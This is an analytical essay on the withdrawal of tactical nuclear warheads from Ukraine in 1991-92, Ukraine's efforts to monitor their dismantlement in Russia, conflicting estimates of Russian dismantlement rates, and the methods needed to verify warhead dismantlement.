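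In November 1991 Gorbachev told a Japanese news agency that his October pledges would eliminate 15,000 nuclear weapons. Handler thinks that this number included strategic warheads. In May 1992 the CIA attributed about 1,200 strategic warheads to the Soviet and Russian pledges, and counted another 2,700 warheads still awaiting dismantlement under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles. If Gorbachev included both groups, about 11,100 tactical warheads were due for destruction. That is more than the 9,000 at the top of the CIA's November range, and it suggests that the tactical stock was closer to 15,000 than to 7,500. Gorbachev's statement is better evidence than a newspaper's calculation because he presumably had official figures, but he gave only a round number and did not say what it covered.

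The independent evidence was strongest for launchers, aircraft, ships and storage sites, which American satellites could see. There was no independent count of the warheads, and the CIA's wide range for 1991 reflects that uncertainty better than the single totals given by Arbatov and by Norris and Arkin.

### Ukraine's share

Estimates for Ukraine alone vary almost as much. The table gives the number of tactical warheads there in 1991, before the last withdrawals. Handler collected all the figures except the last. The American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL published that one alongside an interview with Ukraine's former military intelligence chief, but gave no source for it.

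| Source | Basis | Tactical warheads |
|---|---|---|
| *Krasnaya Zvezda*, the military newspaper, January 1992 | "Experts' figures" | 2,605 |
| *Komsomolskaya Pravda*, March 1992 | 2,390 left after 57 per cent had gone | 5,560 (calculated) |
| Marshal Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, May 1992 | About 2,000 weapons of all kinds left, a third of the original number | About 4,000 (calculated) |
| General Maslin, June 1996 | Statement at a conference | About 2,000 |
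| White House, June 1996 | Fact sheet | About 2,500 |
| RFE/RL | No source given | 2,800–4,200 |

The highest figure probably comes from a misunderstanding. If 57 per cent of the warheads had gone, the 2,390 left would be 43 per cent of an original stock of 5,560. But nine days before the newspaper's report, General Zelentsov had told a press conference that 57 per cent of the weapons "slated for destruction" had left Ukraine. If his percentage applied to only some of the tactical warheads, as it may have, it cannot be used with the number left to calculate the total. The newspaper may also have confused the warheads removed with those remaining. If 2,390 was the number already removed, the original stock would have been 4,193, which is almost exactly the top of RFE/RL's range, though that may be a coincidence.

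The CIA estimated that the republics outside Russia had between 3,000 and 6,000 tactical warheads in total in the autumn of 1991, which also counts against the figure of 5,560. If 5,560 were correct, even the top of the CIA's range would leave only 440 for Belarus and the remaining republics, and Handler calculates that Belarus alone may have had between 275 and 419.

American officials gave inconsistent totals for Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan together. In 1994 the Pentagon said more than 4,000 tactical warheads had returned to Russia from the three countries, but in 1997 it said there had been roughly 2,600. If Ukraine had 2,500, the 1997 total leaves only about 100 for Belarus and Kazakhstan. But *Izvestia* reported in May 1992 that about 200 warheads and bombs had left Belarus in the previous month alone.

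The November 1991 memorandum allows a rough check that does not rely on anyone's statement about warheads in Ukraine. According to the CIA, Ukraine had 16 per cent of the active short-range missile launchers, 15 per cent of the nuclear-capable guns, 13 per cent of the tactical aircraft and 18 per cent of the stores that served combat units. If it also had 13 to 18 per cent of the CIA's total number of warheads, it held between about 1,000 and 2,700. Adding the missing air-defence warheads would raise the upper figure to about 3,200. This range fits the figures between 2,000 and 2,605 better than it fits 4,000, but it cannot rule out 4,000, because Ukraine was close to NATO and may have held more than its proportional share.

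Those three lower figures may all rely on the same Russian military records, and none of the sources explained how it had counted, so they cannot be treated as separate confirmations. Maslin should be the best witness because his directorate kept such records, but he said that 3,500 weapons, including about 2,000 tactical ones, had left Ukraine in the previous three years, although the tactical withdrawal had finished four years before his statement. His numbers also leave only 1,500 strategic warheads, 300 fewer than he had counted in 1993.

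## Ukraine's demand to monitor its warheads, 1991-1996

In December 1991 Ukraine agreed to send its warheads to Russia, and Russia agreed that Ukraine would help supervise their destruction. Article 6 of the Alma-Ata agreement, which Handler quotes, required tactical warheads to go to "central factory premises for dismantling under joint supervision" by 1 July 1992. Article 4 of the Minsk agreement, nine days later, provided for Russia, Ukraine and Belarus to take part in destroying the weapons from Ukraine and Belarus, under the "joint control" of the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), the loose association that most former Soviet republics had just formed.

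"Control" in these translations probably means checking rather than command. The Russian verb *kontrolirovat* usually means "to check", and JPRS's *Arms Control* (1992), a US government series of translated press reports, renders it as "monitor". Ukraine therefore had a right to check that Russia destroyed the weapons, but the passages Handler quotes do not specify how many observers it could send, which plants they could enter or what records they could see.

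The two agreements also differed on what had to happen by 1 July 1992. The Alma-Ata agreement required tactical warheads to reach the factories by then, while the Minsk agreement, in translation, required them to be dismantled. Russian generals later said that dismantling them would take until 2000. Officials in Kyiv who relied on the Minsk wording could therefore expect the warheads to be destroyed by that summer, while officers in Moscow could consider the promise kept once all the warheads had reached the factories.

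### The halt of early 1992

Shipments under the agreement began in January 1992. Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, said on 24 January that 35 per cent of the tactical warheads had left, and on 6 February that half had. He suspended the shipments on 23 February and announced the halt on 12 March, saying Ukraine had no assurance that Russia was dismantling the weapons.

Kravchuk may have been right about the dismantling. In his 1995 book *Bridled Ambition*, which Handler cites, Mitchell Reiss blames a backlog at the Russian plants. On 6 May, General Zelentsov of the 12th Main Directorate told journalists that Russia would start eliminating tactical weapons in four weeks. If he meant the first dismantling of weapons from Ukraine, Russia had not dismantled any of them when Kravchuk stopped the trains.

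Ukraine's press attaché in Moscow, Vadim Dolganov, gave a different reason for the halt. He said Ukraine had been "unable to say exactly where and how this weaponry was going". He was complaining that Kyiv did not know which depots held the warheads. Without that information, it could not have told its observers where to look.

Foreign governments received conflicting accounts. A week after the announcement, news reports from Moscow said that Kravchuk had backed down after a telephone call with Yeltsin, and NATO officials said that Ukraine's foreign ministry had assured them the transfer would finish by July. In the Los Angeles Times' *Ukraine Switches Signals Again on Nuclear Weapons*, Kravchuk's chief administrator denied that the call had taken place and said the report was false. The ministry's disarmament expert, Valery Kuchynsky, said that his letter to NATO was consistent with the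 halt. He said Ukraine would still send all the weapons by 1 July, but only if Russia was going to dismantle them, because "if they leave Ukraine, we don't want them to be used".

Some observers doubted that monitoring was the real issue. The Moscow newspaper *Izvestia* reported that many of them saw the halt as a way to press Russia in the dispute over the Black Sea Fleet and other former Soviet forces. Yuriy Kostenko, who chaired a Ukrainian parliamentary commission on national security, also had aims that inspectors at a Russian plant could not have met. In May, an interviewer asked him whether the reason for the halt was the lack of guarantees that Russia would destroy the weapons, or something else. His reply appears in the 29 June 1992 issue of JPRS's *Arms Control*. He argued that Ukraine had inherited a right to the weapons and needed security guarantees and Western aid before giving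 them up, and that the missiles were too valuable to hand over for nothing.

However, the president and the foreign ministry consistently asked for proof of destruction. Ukraine also resumed shipments after an agreement on monitoring, though it had obtained neither security guarantees nor compensation for the tactical warheads. This suggests that the demand for monitoring was genuine, even if some politicians also found it useful.

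The halt may not have stopped any trains. According to Reiss, the Russian military had already planned to pause shipments for a few weeks after 23 February, so Kravchuk was trying to prevent them from resuming. Reiss claims that Russia ignored Kravchuk and began moving warheads again in late March, as planned. He thinks this explains how the remaining half of the stock could have left so soon after the two presidents reached an agreement in mid-April.

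The Russian general staff gave a different account at the time, telling *Nezavisimaya Gazeta* that it was catching up with an interrupted schedule. *Izvestia* also reported that returning to the schedule was difficult. But if officers had moved warheads against the wishes of Ukraine's president, they had good reason not to tell reporters.

The number of trains gives Reiss's claim some support. *Izvestia* reported that Ukrainian officers cleared four trains after the April agreement. General Vitaly Yakovlev of the 12th Main Directorate said that the "last transfer" had removed about 1,000 tactical weapons, an average of 250 per train if the four trains carried them all. Strategic warheads apparently travelled in groups of 60 when they began leaving in 1994, and at that rate 1,000 warheads would need about 17 trains. Four trains could still have been enough, since tactical warheads are often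 smaller and the trains may have been longer. If four were not enough, some of the warheads left on trains that the Ukrainian officers did not clear.

### The April agreement

Yeltsin and Kravchuk signed the agreement on 16 April 1992. The United States was not a party to it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Russia, Ukraine Sign Accord on Nuclear Arms Destruction*, Kravchuk told a visiting American delegation that he had signed, and Russia's foreign minister told Secretary of State Baker by telephone that Yeltsin had done the same.

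The agreement's full title describes a procedure for moving nuclear munitions from Ukraine to "central pre-factory bases" in Russia for dismantling and destruction. These bases stored warheads before they entered the plants. Handler says an accompanying protocol detailed how the two countries would control the destruction. The US Senate Armed Services Committee printed a translation of the agreement and its protocols in the record of its August 1992 START hearings.

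According to Russian generals and newspapers, about ten officers from the Ukrainian defence ministry watched crews load warheads from the stores and then gave the trains permission to leave. Yakovlev said they also made sure the trains reached the border. All of them had previously helped maintain nuclear weapons, so they would have recognised what they were looking at, and Russia had few secrets to protect from them.

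The table shows what Ukrainians could observe at each stage of the tactical withdrawal.

| Stage | Ukrainian access | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Loading in Ukraine | About ten defence ministry officers | Russian generals; *Izvestia* |
| Rail journey inside Ukraine | The same officers, as far as the border | Yakovlev; *Izvestia* |
| Rail journey inside Russia | None described | – |
| Arrival at Russian stores | None described | Russian statements that the warheads had arrived |
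| Dismantlement | Promised | Disputed |

Russia had records that could have linked these stages. On 3 June its defence ministry said that custodians registered every nuclear weapon individually. With the serial numbers of the departing warheads, a Ukrainian observer could have looked for the same numbers at a Russian plant. But the generals who described the withdrawal to the press in May did not mention giving Ukraine a list of serial numbers or receipts from Russian storage sites.

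Nor could officers who watched the loading tell from it whether any warheads remained in Ukraine's other depots.

### The dispute over the last train

The last train crossed the border at 1.30 a.m. on 6 May 1992. Later that day, Zelentsov announced in Moscow that Ukraine had no tactical warheads left. Dolganov, at the same press conference, said he was pleased to hear it but could not confirm it. He had spoken the day before to the leaders of Ukraine's parliament and defence ministry.

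Kravchuk, in Washington for talks with President Bush, told reporters on 6 May that the weapons would all be gone by 1 July, as planned. His defence minister, Konstantin Morozov, told the BBC that people should not take the words of "Moscow's representatives" too literally. Yet the press centre of Morozov's ministry announced the same day that the last warheads had left during the night.

Kravchuk largely accepted the news on 7 May. He told CNN that all tactical weapons had left Ukraine except those in the Black Sea Fleet, and that he could not say when the fleet's weapons would go. But the Russian generals had included torpedo and naval cruise missile warheads among the weapons removed. Kravchuk may have been thinking of warheads still aboard ships, or his information may have been out of date. A list of the fleet's weapons could have settled the matter, but neither side published one.

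Each side blamed the other for the confusion. Dolganov said the CIS command should have told Ukraine's leaders before it told the press, and complained that in practice Ukraine could not control the nuclear weapons on its territory. Zelentsov replied that Ukrainian officers had monitored the withdrawal and that their ministry knew the last train had left. He said Ukraine's leaders should find out why the ministry had not told them. Yakovlev pointed out that Kravchuk had flown to America on the morning of 5 May, nearly a day before the withdrawal ended.

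Reiss concludes that the Ukrainian military had only a "rudimentary ability to monitor the withdrawals" and did not realise that all the weapons were gone until Russia announced it. Zelentsov's account of officers beside the trains is consistent with this. The officers could have seen every warhead on the last train without knowing it was the last, or their report could have been slow to reach the government.

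The two sides may also have been using different timetables. Zelentsov and the Ukrainian defence ministry said the withdrawal had finished 25 days early, which suggests a working schedule that ended on 31 May. Kravchuk was still giving the Alma-Ata date of 1 July. The Russian general staff had also mentioned July to *Nezavisimaya Gazeta*, which published the report on the day the last train left.

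Whatever caused the confusion, Ukraine's president could not say for about a day whether his country still had tactical nuclear weapons. Ukraine had its best access to the warheads as they left, because the depots were on its territory and its officers were present.

Kyiv depended on the Russian side to tell it whether the warheads had arrived. *Izvestia* quoted Marshal Shaposhnikov, the commander of the CIS forces, on 8 May as saying that all the weapons from Belarus and Ukraine were at the pre-factory bases. But Zelentsov had said two days earlier that some were still on the way and others had gone elsewhere for lack of room. The last trains may have arrived in those two days, but the overcrowded stores are less likely to have found room for the diverted warheads. Shaposhnikov may have been speaking loosely. Zelentsov refused to tell reporters where the weapons were because he did not want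 terrorists to find out.

### Ukrainian observers in Russia

At the press conference on 6 May, Zelentsov promised that representatives of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan would monitor the destruction. A two-sentence report in *Izvestia* on 24 June, carried in full in the 27 July issue of JPRS's *Arms Control* (1992), said that destruction had begun at Arzamas-16, a closed town with a weapons laboratory and a warhead plant. It added that observers from Ukraine were expected, to make certain that Russia was destroying the weapons and not storing them. Because work had started before the observers arrived, they could not have seen the first warheads taken apart.

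General Oleksandr Skipalskiy, who headed Ukraine's military intelligence in the 1990s, told RFE/RL that Russia never allowed proper monitoring. Kyiv had asked to follow each step of the transfer, but by his account the Russians only showed the observers a building they said was the processing facility and did not let anyone inside, so he says no Ukrainian witnessed the disposal of the warheads.

In his post, Skipalskiy could have learned what the observers reported. But he was speaking more than thirty years later, during Russia's war against Ukraine. He had also opposed the transfer from the start, and his service had written a report calling for its cancellation. He does not name the plant, give a date or say whether he was among the visitors. He may also be describing a single visit, in which case other observers could have had better access elsewhere or at another time.

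He also remembers local officials in western Ukraine resisting the removals, and *Izvestia* reported in May 1992 that local authorities and political groups there had picketed the trains. He says the shipments stopped for two weeks after his report went to the president, then resumed without explanation. The official suspension lasted more than seven weeks, from 23 February to 16 April. He may have misremembered, or he may have been counting from the public announcement on 12 March, since two weeks from then would end in late March, when Reiss says Russia resumed the shipments.

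The Russian statements were made much closer to the events, but they are weaker evidence of what observers saw because both Zelentsov and *Izvestia* were describing future visits. Zelentsov also had an interest in reassuring Ukraine and the West, since his directorate wanted the warheads in Russia. Only a report by an observer who had been inside, or a Russian record of the visit, would directly contradict Skipalskiy. The evidence from 1992 shows that Russia promised access to the dismantling and that Ukraine planned to use it, but not that any Ukrainian saw a warhead taken apart.

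Even good access to Arzamas-16 would have let Ukraine monitor only part of the dismantlement, because other plants also dismantled warheads. Kravchuk said in June 1992 that Russia could not finish destroying the tactical weapons before 2000, so Ukraine would have needed observers at several plants for about eight years.

### The Trilateral Statement

Ukraine had more bargaining power over the strategic warheads because it kept them until it had an agreement. It took some missiles out of service in 1993 but stored their warheads on its own territory. The only warheads known to have gone to Russia that year were a few that needed repair, including two that left in October after political delays.

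Pifer's *The Trilateral Process* (2011) lists four questions that Ukraine wanted answered before it gave up the strategic weapons. Three concerned security guarantees, the value of the uranium in the warheads, and the cost of eliminating missiles and silos. The fourth was how, where and under what conditions the weapons would be eliminated.

In September 1993 Yeltsin and Kravchuk appeared to have settled these matters at Massandra in Crimea. Kravchuk said that Russia would process the uranium from the warheads into fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power stations. The fuel would have been some evidence that Russia had dismantled the warheads, but only if Russia had been obliged to use the uranium from them and Ukraine could verify where it came from. The deal collapsed almost immediately. American, Russian and Ukrainian diplomats had held their first three-way meeting in August, and Washington now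 decided to take a more direct part in brokering a solution.

On 14 January 1994 Kravchuk, Yeltsin and President Bill Clinton signed the Trilateral Statement in Moscow. Ukraine promised to send at least 200 warheads to Russia within ten months and the others in "the shortest possible time". In secret letters, Kravchuk promised to return them all within three years and set out a schedule. Russia promised 100 tons of reactor fuel within the same ten months, with $60 million from the United States to start the process. According to Handler, the terms also provided for Ukrainian representatives to "supervise" the dismantling of the warheads.

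Under this clause, as under the promise made at Alma-Ata more than two years earlier, Ukraine was to supervise the dismantling. Handler's account of the Trilateral Statement does not specify which plants Ukraine's representatives could enter, how they would identify the warheads, or what would happen if Russia refused them access. It also records no right for Americans to watch, although Washington was now a party to the agreement and was helping to pay for it. Pifer's summary of what Ukraine received lists security assurances, compensation, and help with eliminating missiles, silos and bombers, but not supervision of the dismantling.

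On 10 May 1994 Russia and Ukraine signed an agreement to implement the statement. According to Handler's summary, the agreement's first article required Russia to deliver 1,800 fuel assemblies, give or take 100, containing uranium enriched to 4.4 per cent. They would come in four consignments of 25 tons, due by March, April, June and September 1994. Ukraine could check the deliveries without Russia's help by weighing them and counting the assemblies at its own power stations.

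But Ukraine could not tell from the fuel what had happened to the warheads. Handler finds no sign that Russia had to make the fuel from uranium in Ukraine's weapons, so Russia could have supplied all of it from other stocks and left those warheads in storage. The exchange did give Kyiv leverage, because Ukraine could stop sending warheads if the fuel stopped arriving, but it could not use this leverage to secure monitoring after the last warhead had left.

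Ukraine had already lost that leverage over its tactical warheads, which had gone to Russia without any promise of payment. In January 1994 Kravchuk said that experts from Ukraine, Russia and the United States would determine the warheads' value. By then the warheads had been in Russia for twenty months, and Ukraine could not examine them to check their number or uranium content. Press reports in May put the compensation at $500 million, to be set against Ukraine's energy debts, but Ukraine and Russia were still negotiating in September 1997.

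### The 333 warheads reported dismantled

The first strategic warheads under the Trilateral Statement left Ukraine in early March 1994. By November Russia had taken 400, twice the minimum for the first ten months. According to a December report, 333 of the 422 warheads scheduled for removal (79 per cent) had been dismantled.

In October 1994 Carter told Congress that Ukraine had taken 610 warheads off deployment. About 400 had reached Russia by November, and Russia had reportedly dismantled 333 by December. Those 333 were 17 to 22 per cent of the strategic warheads Ukraine held in 1991, depending on whether the total comes from the treaty data or the Pentagon briefing.

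Ukraine could check the number of warheads removed because they left from bases on its own territory. They went in trainloads of about 60, so 422 warheads would have required seven or eight trains. The United States could compare the total with the missiles that Ukraine had taken out of service, although the treaty data gave only an assumed number of warheads for each missile.

Neither government could confirm the 333 in this way. Ukraine would have needed observers in the dismantlement plants with a list of the warheads it had shipped. The supervision clause entitled it to send representatives, but that does not show they were present for all 333. Handler records no such right for the United States, whose satellites could not see inside the plants.

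The reported pace was about 37 warheads a month from March to December, which is slow enough to be plausible. At that pace, Russia would have dismantled most of these warheads within months of their arrival, while tactical warheads that had left Ukraine in 1992 could wait until 2000. Russia may have given priority to the strategic warheads because Ukraine could still withhold the others. Alternatively, the figure may have included warheads that had entered a plant but were still intact. Kyiv would have needed the plants' records for individual warheads to tell which explanation was correct.

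## How many warheads Russia dismantled

Officials used the same few words for different stages, so the doubt over whether a warhead counted as dismantled once it had entered a plant applied to the whole arsenal. A withdrawn warhead has left its missile, aircraft or front-line depot, and a stored warhead is intact in a bunker. In 1991 and 1992 Russian officials told American negotiators that crews disabled each warhead before moving it so that it could not produce a nuclear explosion, then disabled it further before handing it to a plant. The Americans had suggested removing parts such as fuses, power supplies and tritium, a gas that boosts the explosion. That would leave the plutonium and uranium inside.

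A protocol to the April 1992 agreement between Russia and Ukraine, which Handler quotes, defined the later stages. Dismantling meant taking a weapon apart and extracting "the warhead". Destruction meant demolishing or deforming the casing and components, and removing the nuclear material so that nobody could reuse it in a weapon. Under these definitions, a Russian general could report a weapon as dismantled while its nuclear material was still in place. American officials generally used "dismantled" for the whole process, and both sides also spoke of "eliminated" warheads.

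Reductions in deployed forces added to the confusion about how many warheads Russia had dismantled. The Department of Defense's *Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan, and Belarus*, part of a November 1997 survey of weapons proliferation, reports that the former Soviet states had eliminated or deactivated about 1,300 launchers equipped with some 4,100 warheads. But it adds that neither START treaty required anyone to eliminate the warheads.

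### What Russian officials claimed

The table lists the main Russian claims about the whole arsenal or all tactical weapons. Handler collected them and calculated most of the yearly averages.

| Date | Speaker | Claim | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1992 | Minatom officials and others | 8,000–10,000 warheads since 1985 | 1,300–1,700 |
| April 1993 | Mikhailov | 13,000 since 1987, including 3,000 in 1992 | About 2,200 |
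| March 1997 | Mikhailov | Half of the arsenal | 2,500–3,200, if he was counting from 1991–92 |
| September 1997 | Lev Ryabev, a senior Minatom official | Current rate | Well over 2,000 |
| February 1998 | Igor Sergeyev, by then defence minister | More than 10,000 dismantling "operations" | About 1,600, if each operation was one warhead |
| April 1998 | Russian representatives at NATO | 80 per cent of the promised tactical cuts | 1,300–2,000 |
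| July 1998 | Ryabev | Current rate | Several hundred |

Mikhailov told reporters in April 1993 that dismantling 13,000 warheads in "six odd years" averaged 3,000 a year. Those figures give an average nearer 2,000. He may have applied the 1992 rate to the whole period, although he also said that dismantling had sped up that year.

Even if the 13,000 is right, the arsenal may not have shrunk by that many. Gennady Novikov, a specialist at a Russian weapons laboratory, said in 1992 that warheads usually lasted 10 to 15 years, so the plants had to dismantle 2,000 to 3,000 a year and replace them with new ones. At that rate, routine replacement would account for 12,000 to 18,000 dismantled warheads in six years without reducing the arsenal. Mikhailov later said that the arsenal had fallen by almost 15,000 since the beginning of 1986, which is hard to reconcile with Novikov's account. For both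 the 13,000 and the 15,000 to be right, Russia would have had to dismantle about 2,000 warheads in 1986 and replace almost none of the 15,000.

Routine replacement might also explain why Ryabev gave such different rates less than a year apart. In July 1998 he was speaking of warheads dismantled under agreements made at the end of the Cold War. The earlier figure he gave foreign specialists may have included warheads that had reached the end of their service lives. Alternatively, dismantlement may have slowed sharply. In November 1996 General Igor Valynkin of the 12th Main Directorate told a parliamentary hearing that the plants were not meeting their dismantlement plans. More than 2,000 weapons past their service lives were in storage, he said, and this backlog would grow several-fold at the current rate. Mikhailov said in February 1998 that the plants had met their plan for 1997, but he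 did not say how many warheads the plan covered.

Besides the ambiguous half of the anti-aircraft warheads, the Russians told NATO that they had destroyed all the warheads for missile defence, 80 per cent of the artillery shells, battlefield missile warheads and mines, and a third of the naval warheads. Handler assumed that only the army's share was unfinished, applied the percentages to outside estimates of each stock, and concluded that Russia had eliminated between 8,000 and 12,000 tactical warheads. His result therefore includes the errors in those estimates and any in the Russian percentages.

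Several generals gave figures for warheads from Ukraine alone. General Yakovlev said in December 1993 that Russia had destroyed more than 1,300 tactical weapons from Ukraine in the past year, and in June 1994 that it had eliminated 1,500 since about July 1992. These figures are minimums for Russia's total, since the plants were probably also dismantling warheads from elsewhere.

Yakovlev, Maslin and Valynkin said that Ukrainians had observed or supervised this work, which contradicts General Skipalskiy's account. In the passages Handler quotes, none of the three said which stages the observers had seen.

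### What satellites could show

American officials generally estimated that Russia dismantled between 1,000 and 2,000 warheads a year, basing much of this estimate on what Russian officials told them. In January 1992 the CIA told the Senate that its only direct information on Russia's dismantlement capacity came from diplomatic conversations, in which Russian officials had given figures from under 1,500 to about 4,000 warheads a year. A Pentagon official who heard the 4,000 figure from the head of the Russian programme got the impression that the real rate was 1,000 to 1,500.

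Satellites provided some independent evidence. In May 1992 the CIA said it judged from satellite images that the plant at Zlatoust-36 had done most of the dismantling so far. In May 1995 an Energy Department official told the Senate that his department was highly confident that Russia was moving warheads to the plants and nuclear material away from them. He thought this suggested a "significant" rate of dismantlement.

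Bukharin and Luongo (1999) point out in *U.S.-Russian Warhead Dismantlement Transparency* that warheads are too small to monitor from space. An analyst could see a train arrive without knowing how many warheads were on it. One Russian specialist said that an average train carried 50 weapons, while an army officer said that only one or two wagons on each train held any and the others were camouflage. Warheads might also wait for months in the military stores beside the plants.

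The plants' production work made the traffic still harder to interpret. A warhead that arrived for repair could leave intact, and nuclear material could leave for reprocessing and return in a new weapon. According to Bukharin and Luongo, Sverdlovsk-45 reportedly made the nuclear assemblies for most strategic missile warheads and sent them to Zlatoust-36, which built them into finished warheads. A shipment between the two towns could therefore have been part of production. Handler thinks some warheads may also have gone through two plants to be dismantled, in which case an analyst could count them twice.

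In the spring of 1995 the Pentagon acknowledged in a written answer to Congress that national technical means could provide "no precise data on the direction and rate" of Russian dismantlement to check Moscow's statements. It estimated that Russia could have dismantled 2,700 to 5,200 warheads by early 1995 if it intended to meet its reduction goals by 2003, but said that Russian comments about slowdowns might mean as few as 1,500 tactical warheads had been dismantled.

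None of these figures came from observing the plants. The Pentagon worked out the higher range from what Russia needed to do to meet its deadline. The lower figure matches Yakovlev's figure for tactical weapons from Ukraine and may have come from him.

The Pentagon's other estimates also suggest that it was getting little new information. In October 1994 it said that Russia had dismantled at least 5,000 warheads since 1991. Three years later it estimated that the stockpile had fallen by "more than 5,000" since 1992, to 25,000 in January 1997. Handler calculates that this is about 1,000 a year, and reasons that officials confident that Russia was dismantling 2,000 a year would have reported a fall of about 10,000. The later figure was for the net fall in the stockpile, so new production could explain part of the difference.

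Most of the disagreement was over tactical warheads. The Department of Defense judged that most of the warheads Russia had eliminated were strategic, so if the total was close to 5,000, fewer than 2,500 were tactical. The PIR Center's *Yaderny Kontrol Digest №12 1999*, a Russian journal on nuclear policy, cites estimates of more than 10,000 warheads dismantled in six years, only about 2,000 of them strategic. That leaves some 8,000 tactical warheads, more than three times as many.

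The United States published its dismantlement figures, which *Managing Military Uranium and Plutonium* gives as 1,595 warheads in 1991, 1,856 in 1992, 1,556 in 1993 and 1,369 in 1994, a total of 6,376. In June 1995 General Maslin said that Russia had destroyed "several thousand" weapons, more than the United States had. If he meant the same four years, his claim exceeds the top of the Pentagon's range. The United States had no way to check it. Russia's sales of diluted weapons uranium to the United States were evidence that it was using up some of the material, but not that it had dismantled any particular warhead.

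### Handler's storage calculation

Handler instead estimated how many warheads Russia would have had to dismantle for the rest to fit into its stores. He began with the common estimate of the 1991–92 arsenal and subtracted the warheads that did not need storage in Russia at the time. Then he added the strategic warheads that entered storage by the end of 1998 from the other republics and from retired Russian forces. The table pairs the lower estimate of the arsenal with the higher estimate of storage space, and the higher estimate of the arsenal with the lower estimate of space.

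| Step | Fewest dismantled | Most dismantled |
|---|---|---|
| Arsenal in 1991–92 | 30,000 | 32,000 |
| Subtract strategic warheads in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus | 3,311 | 3,311 |
| Subtract warheads on missiles in Russia | 7,082 | 7,082 |
| Warheads in Russian stores, rounded | 19,600 | 21,600 |
| Add strategic warheads entering the stores by the end of 1998 | 5,303 | 5,303 |
| Warheads needing storage by 1998 | 24,900 | 26,900 |
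| Subtract space in the stores | 17,700 | 10,030 |
| Warheads that Russia had to dismantle | 7,200 | 16,870 |
| Average per year over eight years | 900 | About 2,100 |

The result depends heavily on the size of the original arsenal. With the CIA's range of 25,000 to 35,000 warheads, the same steps give between 2,200 and 19,870 dismantled, or roughly 275 to 2,500 a year.

The calculation also assumes that the stores were not overfilled, but there is evidence that they were. Besides the reports from 1992, two Russian analysts estimated in 1994 that the rear-area stores had been at 118 to 207 per cent of capacity after the tactical withdrawals. Handler thought dismantling had probably eased the crowding by then. But in November 1996, when Valynkin complained about the dismantlement plans, he also said the stores were overloaded.

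Even moderate overfilling would undermine the lower estimate. If the stores had room for 17,700 warheads, they could have held all 24,900 at 141 per cent of capacity, which is well within the two analysts' range for the rear-area stores. Russia would not have needed to dismantle any warheads to make them fit. If the stores had room for only 10,030, they would have had to hold about two and a half times their capacity. Some dismantlement is therefore much more likely if Handler's lower estimate of the space is right, as he thought it might be.

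Dismantling may not have freed as much space as the calculation assumes. In 1993 the CIA reported that, according to the Russians, plutonium from dismantled weapons was stored at military sites. If the plutonium containers went into the bunkers the warheads had left, they took up some of the space that other warheads could have used.

Handler also estimated how many warheads the plants could dismantle. A retired worker from Arzamas-16 recalled that his shop had assembled 30 weapons a month in the early 1960s. If each of the four plants could dismantle weapons at that rate, the total would be 1,440 a year. Handler thought that a complex built to maintain 30,000 to 40,000 warheads could probably dismantle 1,500 to 2,000 a year even at half capacity. These estimates make the middle of the claimed range plausible, but the plants were short of money and may have dismantled fewer warheads than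 they could.

### How many warheads could have remained

The uncertainty about the rate adds to the uncertainty about the original stock. Suppose that Russia had between 25,000 and 35,000 warheads at the start of 1992, including those it had yet to collect from the other republics, and dismantled between 1,000 and 3,000 a year for the next six years. If it built no new ones, the smallest and largest stocks at the end of 1997 would be:

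25,000 − (6 × 3,000) = 7,000

35,000 − (6 × 1,000) = 29,000

The range is now 22,000 warheads wide, up from 10,000. The unknown dismantlement rate accounts for 12,000 of that, more than the 10,000 that comes from uncertainty about the original stock.

Russia built some new warheads, though probably few by Soviet standards. Handler counts about 77 that it may have needed for newly deployed strategic missiles, and Yakovlev said in 1994 that the plants had stopped making tactical weapons. Replacing old warheads complicates the estimate more, because each replacement offsets one dismantlement. Bukharin and Luongo estimate that the Soviet complex built or refurbished about 3,500 warheads a year in the mid-1980s, and cite Ryabev's January 1999 statement that production had fallen to less than a tenth of its 1990 level. If the 1990 level was also about 3,500, making a tenth of that each year for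 six years would add 2,100 warheads to both ends of the range. Output may have been higher in the early 1990s.

Later estimates suggest that neither end of the range is likely. SIPRI, the peace research institute in Stockholm, estimates that Russia had about 10,000 warheads in 2001. If Russia had only 7,000 at the end of 1997, it would have had to build thousands more to reach that number. If it had 29,000, it would have had to dismantle 4,750 a year to get down to 10,000 by the end of 2001, faster than any rate it claimed to have achieved. But SIPRI may have counted only active warheads, in which case thousands of retired ones could still have been in storage.

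The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) estimates that Russia had about 4,400 warheads assigned to its forces in March 2026, and US Strategic Command puts the arsenal at about 4,600. Even if the Soviet stock was only 25,000, Russia has withdrawn at least 20,000 warheads from service since 1991. It has probably dismantled most of them, since they would be well past their service lives, but the number it had dismantled by 1997 cannot be worked out from the present total.

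## What verified dismantlement requires, and why it was not agreed

An outside inspector could have confirmed that Russia had dismantled a particular warhead only by following it from a military store to a plant, and then following its plutonium and uranium to a store for nuclear material. In 1996 the US Department of Energy, which runs the American warhead plants, asked a group of experts how foreign inspectors might do this at its sites under a future treaty with Russia. *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* (Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, 2010) summarises the group's 1997 report and several trials of similar methods.

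### One warhead from store to plant

Verified dismantlement starts with the owner declaring which warhead it will dismantle, what type it is, where it is and when the work will begin. The inspector then has to establish that the object is a real warhead of that type. The department's experts found this very difficult if inspectors first saw the object at the plant. They concluded that inspectors could tell a strategic warhead from a tactical one, or one type from another, only before the armed forces handed it over. Inspection might therefore have to begin at the missile base or depot, as crews took the warhead off its missile or out of storage.

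At the base, the inspector attaches a tag, which identifies the container, and a seal, which shows whether anyone has opened it. At the plant, the inspector checks that both are intact. The tag, the seal and cameras in the storage areas provide a chain of custody, so the inspector can be confident that the warhead at the plant is the one that left the base. British government researchers who later studied these methods considered tampering a major concern.

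Inspectors next search the empty room where workers will take the warhead apart, looking for hidden warheads, spare parts and undeclared exits. They measure the warhead's radiation outside the room, then wait while the plant's workers take it in and separate the explosives from the plutonium and uranium. The workers bring the parts out in closed containers, which the inspectors measure and seal before searching the room again. If the room is empty and the containers hold material consistent with the warhead that went in, the inspectors have good reason to believe the workers dismantled it.

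Dismantlement is harder to verify at a working plant. At Pantex, the American dismantlement plant in Texas, dismantling one warhead takes five days to three weeks, and safety rules limit how many people can enter each room. The plant also works on several warheads at once, in buildings scattered across the site, so inspectors would have to track each warhead separately. The experts recommended studying the use of a building reserved for monitored dismantlement.

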